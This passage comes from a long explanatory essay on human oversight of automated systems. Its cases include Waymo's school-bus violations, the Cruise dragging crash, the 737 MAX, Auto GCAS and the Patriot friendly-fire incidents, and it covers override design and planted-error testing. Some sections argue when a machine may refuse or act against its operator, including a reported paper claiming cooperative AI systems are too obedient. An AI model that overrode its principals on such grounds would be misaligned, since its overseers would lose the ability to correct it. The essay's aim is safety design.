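In both examples, the danger is a physical object that the vehicle's sensors can detect. In Austin, the bus's signals meant that a child might cross, so driving on was dangerous even if nothing was in the car's way. The agent also described the scene rather than suggesting a path, and a car that accepts "no active signals" as true no longer has a reason to treat driving on as unsafe. A safety check that relies on the same wrong answer can't catch the mistake. This is an inference from the sequence of events, since Waymo hasn't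 explained how its software used the answer, but it would explain how a car that brakes reliably for cyclists could still act on this answer.

The Austin case therefore shows that vehicles do not always reject dangerous advice, but it is weak evidence of how often they reject it. To measure that, a company would need to count every wrong answer, including those its cars rejected. Markey asked for a description of every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo and May Mobility withheld this as confidential, and Motional reported none. Waymo replied on February 17, five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB published its account.

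A safer design would treat the facts an operator supplies as cautiously as the paths an operator suggests. The car could immediately accept an answer that makes it drive more carefully, but require independent evidence before accepting one that makes it drive less carefully.

### The recall and the November query

Most of the known school-bus incidents can't be attributed to operators. The first one that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, investigated happened in Atlanta in September 2025. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) doesn't mention remote assistance.

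Waymo recalled the software that December, and the cause it gave did not involve an agent. It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software could treat a car stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and move the car to clear the road. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 17, before it announced the recall.

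The violations continued. By late January, the Austin school district had recorded 23, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets in Austin by March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo's update. NHTSA will investigate their causes and has not found that the update failed, let alone that agents were to blame. The January 12 case is the only one for which investigators have published an agent's wrong answer. In that case, the car stopped and then moved off too early, as the recalled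 software also did, so the software and the agent may both have contributed.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the cars no longer pass buses, since schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires a record of the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta have depended on people seeing the cars.

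The remedy depends on the cause of the mistake. Better questions and a second check would prevent mistakes like the agent's, but they can't help if the car moves off without requesting human input.

### How operators go wrong

Some mistakes come from outdated knowledge. The yard's operator may not know that an engineer moved the steam valve last week. Images can also go out of date if the scene changes while an agent is reading the question. An answer should therefore expire quickly, as a release does in the yard, and before acting, the vehicle should compare the current scene with the one the agent saw. May Mobility's letter mentions a control that stops its vehicles from executing expired commands. But an expiry time doesn't help with the valve, because the operator is giving a new order based on an old belief, so the truck has to ask what the operator can see now.

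An operator can also give a sensible instruction to the wrong vehicle, as the trainee controller did with flight 907. In the yard, two trucks may have stopped at two white clouds, only one of which is steam. A read-back that includes the place helps the operator notice the mix-up. The truck can also check the order against its own position. If it is in Lane 3, an order to reverse out of Bay 12 must be meant for a different truck.

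Haste is harder to detect, because a careless "No" looks the same in a log as a careful one. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long agents take to resolve a request. A supervisor can read the time from a log, but someone has to review the images to check whether an answer was right, and Waymo's letter describes quality checks on a sample of cases. Agents who want good figures may therefore learn to put speed ahead of accuracy. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until they have had more training. This protects the next car, but it gives agents a reason not to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

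Other people's behaviour can mislead an operator too. Four drivers had passed the bus in Austin before the agent answered, and an agent who saw them might have concluded that the bus's signals were off, though NTSB doesn't say that this happened. Traffic is usually good evidence because most drivers obey most signals. It was poor evidence here because, as Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News, human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. If each driver went because the one in front did, the four also weren't independent evidence. The remedy is to ask about the bus itself, and to log what the operator observed rather than what the traffic was doing.

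Finally, the person giving the instruction may not be authorized to give it. A passer-by can wave a truck forward, and someone with a radio can claim to be in the control room. The companies use encryption, passwords and separate certificates for each kind of task to keep strangers out. These measures verify who sent an instruction, but not whether it is right. According to Waymo's letter, its cars are matched only with agents certified for the request, so the agent in Austin was presumably authorized to answer.

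### When a system should refuse

A system that has detected a possible mistake can do more than ask about it. It can refuse to carry out the instruction, or it can act against it, for example by braking or swerving when the operator has told it to drive on. Let p be the probability that the instruction will cause a loss L, and let K be the harm that the system's own response would do if the instruction was right. If the response would prevent the loss, it is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)K, or

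p > K / (K + L)

For a yard truck that only has to wait, this gives the same threshold as before, about 0.005%. Now suppose the truck is already moving and could swerve into the next lane, but a needless swerve would do 200,000 worth of harm on average. If the loss from hitting a person is still 1,000,000, the truck should swerve only if the risk is above 200,000/1,200,000, or about 17%. A system therefore needs much better evidence to do something risky that nobody asked for than to stay still, which a weak suspicion can justify.

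| What the system has | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A doubtful reading that the operator may be able to explain | Challenge the instruction and wait |
| An answer that contradicts the system's own sensors, with no independent support | Refuse to proceed, and escalate |
| Strong evidence of serious harm within seconds, and a brief action that would prevent it | Act against the instruction, then return control |

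The Austin car belonged in the second row. For the third, the best example comes from fighter aircraft.

### Pulling up for the pilot

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s since 2014. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or concentrate so much on a target that they don't notice the ground. The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path would clear the ground by no more than a set margin, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

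The late trigger is deliberate. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened early would keep interrupting them. Waiting until the last moment at which a recovery still works loses nothing and leaves the pilot time to pull up. After that moment, a competent pilot would have almost no reason to keep going. The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions.

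A pilot can override the recovery manoeuvre, which makes it what Inagaki calls soft protection. A disoriented pilot who fought the recovery could therefore still crash. But an unconscious pilot can't resist it, and one who was only distracted will usually welcome the help.

In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn during training over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it up, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credit the system with saving at least ten pilots. Their claim is more convincing than most about prevented accidents, because flight data record where the aircraft was heading and whether the pilot was responding. A few of the pilots might still have recovered by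 themselves.

This record doesn't justify giving a freight truck the same freedom. The ground stays where the map shows it, and everybody agrees that hitting it is bad. Neither is true of a white cloud. A truck can reasonably brake by itself for a person it has detected, but it has no equally dependable evidence for swerving round the steam.

### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

A guide dog's handler chooses the route and tells the dog when to cross a road. If a car is coming, the dog refuses to step off the kerb. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*. It works because each partner has information the other lacks. The handler knows where they are going, and the dog can see the traffic.

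Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that could do a guide dog's job. They pointed out that a guide dog may go further than refusing an order and insist on a different course of action. A robot would therefore have to understand what its handler wants well enough to serve that aim while disobeying the order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the idea and argues that most cooperative AI systems are too obedient. It sets out a scale of AI agency, discusses what disobedience would mean at different levels, and suggests some initial limits. Both papers propose research rather than report trials, so they don't show that people are safer with a disobedient machine.

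The Waymo car in Austin asked a person in Michigan about a bus that its own sensors were better placed to observe, and then let the answer replace what they had detected. This was odd in the way it would be odd for a guide dog to ask its blind handler whether a car is coming. An agent's advice would be more valuable on something the car can't sense, such as a message from the school district about a bus that has broken down.

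Guide dogs also have advantages over driverless cars. A dog learns to refuse for a small number of hazards, such as traffic and sudden drops, so its handler can usually guess why it has stopped. The handler can also feel a refusal through the harness at once. The two work together for years, while a remote agent deals with each car for a few seconds. A company that wants its operators to take refusals seriously should keep the list of reasons a car can refuse short and teach it to them.

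### Refusing to go and refusing to stop

One objection to letting the system disobey is that it may be the one that is misinformed. A truck that refuses to drive through harmless steam is disobeying an operator who is right, and its designers can't let it disobey only when it is correct.

One reply is to let the system refuse instructions to proceed, but never instructions to stop. If a sensor error makes it refuse to proceed, the company usually loses some time. If it could refuse to stop, the same error could kill someone, and the operator could not prevent it.

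The rule fits the school-bus incidents well. A stop arm is the bus driver's instruction to hold, so while it is out, the bus driver is an operator too. The recalled software moved off because it gave more weight to keeping out of the bus's way, in effect overriding that instruction. On January 12, the bus driver instructed the car to hold and the agent gave it permission to go. If "stop" takes precedence until the person who gave it withdraws it, the car waits until the arms fold, whatever the agent answers.

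But stopping is not always safe, as the truck on the rail crossing showed. A car on a fast road should treat "stop" as an order to pull over at the next safe place, and for an insulin pump, stopping delivery can be as dangerous as continuing it. A better rule is therefore that the system may refuse an instruction to leave its fallback state, but not one to enter it.

This still doesn't cover an order to get out of the way. When firefighters in San Francisco found a Waymo car blocking them, they needed it to move, and a car allowed to refuse could have stayed there. Someone with verified authority at the scene should be able to order a short move to a clear spot, at walking pace, with the car still braking for anyone in front of it. This differs from letting a remote agent send the car past a bus because the firefighter can see the ground around it.

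People can also abuse a right to stop the system, or use it in ways that are very disruptive. Anyone can already halt a driverless car by standing in front of it, and a stop button open to everyone makes that easier. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, and the company refused. A rule for briefly stopping a single car can't settle that dispute, because the district's request would have halted service across the city every school morning and afternoon. Koopman mentions narrower measures Waymo could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

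## When the system is wrong

Letting a truck refuse an instruction protects people only if the truck has the better information. The crew that flew against TCAS at Überlingen overrode a correct instruction, but other operators have faced machines that were wrong. At Warsaw in 1993, the pilots had no control that could correct the machine. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, the pilots' corrections did not last. In San Francisco in 2023, remote staff saw a driverless car's mistake only when the car was already making it.

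A system's *belief* here means the description of the situation that its software acts on, such as "in the air" or "lane clear". The term doesn't imply that the machine has a mind.

### Warsaw: nine seconds without brakes

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. An airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, with reverse thrust from the engines, and with ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers fully raised or engines in reverse could bring an aircraft down in mid-air, so the A320's software blocks both until it registers a landing. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions:

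- The spoilers rise if the aircraft's weight compresses both main landing-gear legs, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots.
- Reverse thrust works only if the weight compresses both legs.
- In their normal mode, the wheel brakes work once the wheels on both sides turn fast enough.

The pilots tilted the aircraft slightly to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels came down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the software in effect classed the aircraft as not landed. The pilot tried the brakes, got no response and asked his colleague to help. The wheel brakes started working only about four seconds after the left wheels came down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

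The software correctly detected that the left wheels were off the ground, while the pilots wrongly thought both sides were down. But the pilots knew they meant to stay on the runway and stop, and the software had no input for that. The investigators found that the crew could not override the block on the spoilers and reverse thrust, even in an emergency.

An override might have been enough to stop the aircraft in time. The investigators calculated that it needed about 310 metres more runway. If the pilots had deployed the spoilers and reversers three seconds after the first touch, the aircraft would have started slowing down almost 500 metres earlier. This comparison is rough because the wheels were lightly loaded, the runway was wet, and the pilots would first have had to work out what was wrong.

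The report puts the crew's decisions first among the causes. After warnings of sudden wind changes, the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They continued even though a cockpit display showed a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit and they could still have abandoned the landing. The tower's wind data were out of date, and the airline's manual did not explain how much extra runway the higher speed required. The aircraft's design also contributed, and the investigators asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override.

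That override would be dangerous if a confused pilot used it in flight. One safeguard would be to enable it only when another sensor showed that the aircraft was at ground level. The flight data suggest this was feasible, because the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero at the first touch and stayed within two feet of zero afterward. The landing conditions in the report don't include the radio altimeter reading.

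### The 737 MAX: a correction that did not last

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX are heavier than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some conditions. AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail.

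On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the aircraft's MCAS software relied on that one sensor. The sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down. The captain brought it back up with the electric trim switches on his control wheel, which interrupted MCAS. But about five seconds after he released the switches, the software read the same faulty sensor and pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

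The pilots could tell that the nose kept dropping when it shouldn't, but they had little chance of identifying the cause. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that Boeing had not communicated the new software well to pilots. Two cut-out switches between the seats did provide a lasting override by disconnecting the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely.

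The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the right switches in March 2019, but still could not regain control. The switches cut power to the motor that MCAS used to move the stabilizer. The pilots' own trim switches relied on the same motor, so the crew had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, and they couldn't turn the wheel because the aircraft was flying too fast. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, about six minutes after takeoff.

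These crews had minutes, compared with nine seconds at Warsaw, but they spent much of that time repeatedly undoing the same command. If each automatic command moves the stabilizer ten units and the pilot reverses eight, after five rounds the stabilizer is ten units out of place, as far as one uncorrected command would have moved it.

According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, lists nine contributing factors. They go well beyond the design of MCAS. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) adds that somebody should have checked it after installation. The first officer's training record included major problems controlling the aircraft.

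But Boeing had also relied on pilots to contain a failure of MCAS. The US accident investigators, whom Kahn and colleagues quote, compared the two fatal flights and the earlier Lion Air flight with Boeing's safety assessment. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed when it rated the danger. A company that accepts a hazard because "the operator will override it" needs evidence that operators will do so.

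### San Francisco: a twentieth of a second

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned reports with its regulator, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws its own conclusions.

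| Seconds from the car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in a Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the driverless car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The car's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
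| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

The software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so it didn't need to recognize her as a pedestrian. But it got her position wrong. It located the impact using the last tracking data from before the collision, when only her raised leg was in view of the relevant laser scanners, and placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software responded to a side impact by moving the car out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software didn't register this because of an error on its map.

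A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, so a person watching that image could have known she was there. At least one member of the remote staff saw her thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. But the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, without guidance from the remote staff. When they connected, it was at most a few seconds from stopping by itself. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

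The Nissan's driver started the chain of events and fled, and the pedestrian had crossed against the signal. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. But it calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, and it acknowledged that an attentive human would not have driven on after the impact. Koopman criticizes the car for accelerating while she was crossing its lane, and its software for losing track of her just after another vehicle hit her a few feet away. He advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports put the company in the best possible light. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the car behaved this way while working as designed.

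### Correcting the action or the belief

A system's software chooses an action by applying rules to its estimate of the situation. An operator can therefore correct the action, by stopping the truck or bringing the nose back up, or correct the estimate, by establishing that the sensor is faulty or that someone is under the car. If she corrects only the action, the software will apply the same rules to the same wrong estimate and issue the same command once her correction ends, so she will have to repeat it.

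Suppose a worker in the freight yard kneels to pick something up in front of Truck 7, below the level its laser scanner covers. The scanner registers a clear lane, but the operator sees him on her camera and presses "stop". If the truck stops only while she holds the button, it will drive at him when she lets go to attend to another truck. If she can enter "person in Lane 3", the software can hold the truck where it is and keep other trucks out of the lane.

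Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and stay inactive if they disagree, so that one faulty sensor can't trigger it. Boeing also limited MCAS to one nose-down push each time the sensors register a high angle, which reduces the damage if MCAS still activates in error.

Correcting a system's belief has a longer-lasting effect than stopping an action, even when the correction is wrong. When the remote agent answered "No" about the school bus in Austin, the answer changed the car's belief, and the car no longer had a reason to wait. A company should therefore let an operator stop an action immediately, without giving a reason. Changing a belief should require the safeguards already proposed for an operator's answers, such as a named source and an expiry time.

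Sometimes nobody can correct the system's error in time, for example because a sensor keeps sending false data. The operator then needs to be able to disconnect the function that uses that data without losing her own control. The 737 MAX's cut-out switches did not meet this requirement because they removed the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. In the yard, a switch that disables a truck's automatic steering should leave its brakes and manual steering working.

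A false belief can also persist inside the company. The remote staff had seen Cruise's car pulling over within seconds of the collision, but according to the company's account, word of the dragging did not spread widely until 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer worked it out from the car's data. Cruise's communications staff had meanwhile drafted a statement that the car stopped completely after the impact, and they kept giving it to reporters for hours after senior managers knew otherwise. A correction that stops a vehicle should also reach the people deciding what to do with the rest of the fleet.

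### What makes an override usable

An operator has to know that the override exists and which symptoms call for it. The Lion Air crew had the right switches within reach, but pilots were trained to use them when the stabilizer moved continuously. MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped when they responded, so the failure didn't look like the one they had trained for. A yard should therefore teach its operators where the switch is and which symptom calls for it, such as "the truck starts again after you have stopped it".

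The override also has to be reachable in time. The time needed is the sum of several delays:

noticing + deciding + reaching the control + sending the signal + the machine's response

Suppose the yard's operator takes two seconds to notice a worker in front of a truck and one second to press the button, and the signal takes 0.3 seconds. A truck moving at 10 mph covers about 15 metres before its brakes start to work, so a button in the control room could not stop it in time to protect someone ten metres ahead. The yard needs a stop button near the lane, a slower truck or a sensor that can detect a kneeling person.

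When no person can react fast enough, the company can make the machine wait. Koopman argues that a driverless car should pause for remote assistance after a detected collision, even if it blocks traffic. If Cruise's car had waited 30 seconds, the remote staff would have had at least 25 seconds to look through its cameras. A longer wait is riskier on a fast road, where another vehicle might hit the stationary car, but this was a city street with a 25 mph limit.

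The override should last until someone releases it. If it expires on a timer, control returns to a system that may still be making the same error. A reminder is a safer way to protect against an operator who forgets. The person who releases the truck should first check whatever was wrong. If the cause was a sensor, an empty lane is not enough evidence that the sensor works.

Finally, the operator must be able to see what the override has done. When the brakes at Warsaw didn't respond, the pilots couldn't easily tell whether the cause was water, a fault or software that still classed the plane as airborne. A short warning such as "left wheels not down" might have prompted them to take off again while they still could. On the MAX, wheels beside the pilots' knees turned visibly whenever the stabilizer moved, but nothing identified MCAS as the cause. The yard's screen should therefore show the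 truck's current action, the software's assessment behind it and whether the override is still in force: "Stopped by operator. Scanner reports lane clear. Truck 7 will not move until released."

### When the operator gives way

Operators often don't try to correct the system, though everything above assumes they do. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish *errors of omission*, in which people do nothing because the machine gave no warning, from *errors of commission*, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice.

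In an early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants do a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid monitored the instruments less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

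In a recent Anthropic test of permission requests, about 86% of testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. These were errors of commission, but the test can't show whether the testers trusted the machine or clicked "yes" out of habit.

People can trust a machine too much even when they aren't under time pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Managers had years to consider whether so many of these people were likely to be thieves. The radiologists in the research by Agarwal and his colleagues made the opposite mistake and gave AI predictions too little weight.

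Giving way to the system can also be reasonable, depending on how common the danger is. Suppose a defence system labels aircraft as hostile or friendly and is wrong about 1% of each, while an operator who judges independently is wrong about 5%. If half of 10,000 aircraft are hostile, she will disagree with a "hostile" label about 295 times, and the system will be right in 84% of those cases. If only 100 of the 10,000 are hostile, she will disagree about 99 times, and the system will be right in only 5%. If she got used to giving way in the first situation and kept doing so in the second, she would shoot down friendly aircraft in most of these disagreements, even though neither her error rate nor the system's had changed.

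### The Patriot's human veto

The US Army's Patriot system detects and tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch missiles at them. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out threats, but a person has to order the launch. In principle, a person can prevent a launch in either mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target. In those cases, the operators had more than a veto, because the system would not have fired without their consent.

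The Army had given operators reasons to trust the system. In its guidance, it made automatic engagement the default and warned that operators would have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. Its training relied on rote drills, and the system had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to react quickly and trust the machine. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, also found fault with the system's software, displays and operating rules, so automation bias was only one of several causes.

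The operators may not have had much independent information either. According to Kahn and colleagues, a person identifying a target manually uses its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an automatic "friend or foe" signal. The automatic mode uses the same four inputs. An operator who checks the machine's label against them is counting the same evidence twice.

A veto prevents a wrong launch only if the operator notices a reason for doubt, trusts that doubt over the machine, and acts in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%. The veto would then stop only one wrong launch in ten, which shows why the formal right to veto is a poor measure of safety. Teaching operators to be bolder improves only the second figure, so even if every operator trusted their doubts, the veto would stop just one wrong launch in four.

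Teaching operators to distrust the machine can also backfire. The US Navy runs a similar system, AEGIS, but trains its crews to rely on human judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS had correctly registered a climbing civilian one.

The operators in both cases needed a separate piece of evidence and enough time to use it. The Patriot crew could have got that evidence by calling the air controllers who knew where coalition aircraft were flying. An aircraft often leaves more time for such a call than a ballistic missile does, so the Army could have kept the fast procedure for missiles and required outside confirmation before firing at anything that might have a crew.

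## Testing the procedure and keeping it working

The Patriot crews formally had a veto, but it stopped too little in practice. A company can find out earlier whether its own procedure works by measuring how it handles ordinary instructions and by planting errors to see who notices them. Before launch, the company can run these tests with recorded scenes and with trucks that can't move. After launch, it has to keep measuring because the software, the staff and the yard all change.

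### What to measure

Of the yard's 10,000 instructions a week, 50 are wrong. Under the stricter detector setting, the trucks challenge 35 of the wrong instructions and 50 correct ones. Suppose operators then correct 31 of the 35 and withdraw two correct instructions because the challenges made them doubt. The remaining figures in the table are invented too.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example week |
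|---|---|---|
| Missed challenges | Wrong instructions that nobody questioned ÷ all wrong instructions | 15/50 = 30% |
| False challenges | Challenges to correct instructions ÷ all correct instructions | 50/9,950 = 0.5% |
| Challenges that changed the decision | Challenges that led to a changed or withdrawn instruction ÷ all challenges | 33/85 = 39% |
| Time to answer | Time from the question's appearance to a usable answer | Median 12 seconds; slowest 5% over 90 seconds |
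| Overrides later judged right | Overrides that a reviewer judges right ÷ overrides with a clear verdict | 12/16 = 75% |
| Time in the fallback state | Minutes that trucks wait on open disagreements ÷ minutes in service | 170/60,000 = 0.3% |

The 39% combines 31 good corrections with two bad ones, so the company should count them separately. It should also count the four wrong instructions that operators confirmed after a challenge. In total, 19 wrong instructions went through that week. A better detector could have caught 15 of them, but stopping the four that operators confirmed would have required a better question or a more attentive operator.

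An average answer time hides the delays that matter. If 95 answers take ten seconds each and five take five minutes each, the average is 24.5 seconds, which doesn't match any truck's wait. The figures also have to include unanswered questions, or they will improve whenever operators give up on the slow ones.

Very fast answers are also a warning sign. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. Answering a question takes less time than taking over a car, but an operator who replies within a second of being interrupted has probably not looked at the camera feed.

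In the example, the operators and trucks overrode each other 20 times, and reviewers couldn't settle four of those cases, so between 60% and 80% of the overrides were correct. The company should keep separate totals for operators who overrode trucks and trucks that overrode operators, because a good record for one can hide a bad record for the other.

### What a low override rate means

Suppose operators override 1% of a system's decisions, and every override turns out to be right. The override records would look the same whether the system was wrong in 1% of its decisions and operators caught every mistake, or it was wrong in 10% and they caught one mistake in ten.

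The difference is in the decisions that operators accepted. None of those are wrong with the better system, but nine in every 99 are wrong with the worse one, so a reviewer who checks 50 of the worse system's accepted decisions at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one wrong decision.

The same ambiguity affects real systems, as the European Data Protection Supervisor discusses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether Viogén is usually right or the officers seldom question it.

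One way to tell whether a low override rate reflects agreement or deference is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the system's, at least in a sample of cases where there is time. An operator who first disagrees in 10% of cases but always switches to the system's view is deferring to it. If she first disagrees in only 1%, the low override rate reflects agreement, though she and the system may be relying on the same evidence.

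Operators may also lack permission to object. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups, and employment advisers were formally allowed to change its decisions. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. More training wouldn't have led advisers in those offices to change more decisions.

Saghafian and colleagues explain that people pay less attention to a machine as it becomes more reliable, which leaves them less able to step in when it fails. If operators override the system less often after a software update, the system may have improved, but the operators may also be watching it less closely. The company needs to plant errors and check whether operators catch them to measure supervision separately.

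### Planting errors

Airport security staff already work with planted errors, which measure their attention and give them practice. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable times, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them.

A yard can do something similar if the tester first locks the truck's brakes through a separate control, so that the truck stays still whatever the answer. For remote assistance, the company can send agents a recorded scene as if it were live, such as a school bus with a van half hiding its stop arms, so that no vehicle depends on the reply. The tests should cover all four combinations of the operator and the system being right or wrong.

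| Who is right | What the tester sets up | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right, system wrong | A false scanner reading in a lane that a worker has checked | The operator reports an empty lane, the worker confirms it, and the truck gets its release in time |
| System right, operator wrong | An outdated notice that the valve will vent, and a trailer in white sheeting | The truck challenges the order to drive on and stays stopped unless someone establishes that the lane is clear |
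| Both right about different things | Real steam with a dummy inside | Nobody releases the truck before a worker has looked |
| Both wrong | A false reading of a solid object, an operator who expects steam, and a card at the valve that reads "ammonia" | The worker's report replaces both explanations, and the yard starts its gas-leak procedure |

Some tests should instead check whether the operator challenges the machine's instructions. For example, testers can plant a scanner fault in a truck so that it tells the operator to send a worker to clear an obstacle that doesn't exist.

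The company also needs a comparison group, because operators may get a scene wrong just because it is hard. It can show the same scene to some operators with the scanner's false report and to others without it. If only the first group gets it wrong, the report misled them. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from software. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

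Operators should know that tests happen, but not when, and a failed test should lead to practice instead of punishment. Frequent tests expose operators to faulty instructions more often, which probably keeps them more alert. The measured miss rate therefore applies only while the tests continue. An operator may also dismiss a real danger as another test, so the required response has to be the same for both.

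### How many tests are enough

Suppose operators catch all 300 planted errors. If their true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A perfect score in 300 trials is consistent with missing one error in 100. After n trials with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/n. A single miss in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the company would need 473 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

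In the earlier example, the operator's word alone was enough only if she missed no more than one person in 400. It takes about 1,200 trials without a miss to show that. Ten operators who each get one planted error per shift, five shifts a week, would complete 300 trials in six weeks and 1,200 in about half a year.

Those totals assume that each trial adds new evidence. If the 300 trials are really 30 scenes shown ten times each, and operators respond the same way every time, the company has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5% even if there are no misses. Dividing 300 varied trials equally among the four cases leaves 75 for each, so the limit for a case with no misses is 3.9%.

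### Surges and lost connections

A procedure that works when requests are tested one at a time can still fail when many arrive together, as in the San Francisco power cut. In a surge test, the company replays a day's requests at two, five and ten times their normal rate and notes when the queue starts to grow. The test should include calls to the emergency hotline, since the same event can overload both the hotline and the request queue.

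The surge should also include planted errors. Agents who cut their time per request from 30 seconds to 15 clear twice as many requests, which would look like a success if the test measured only speed. The planted errors show whether the agents got faster by skipping the check.

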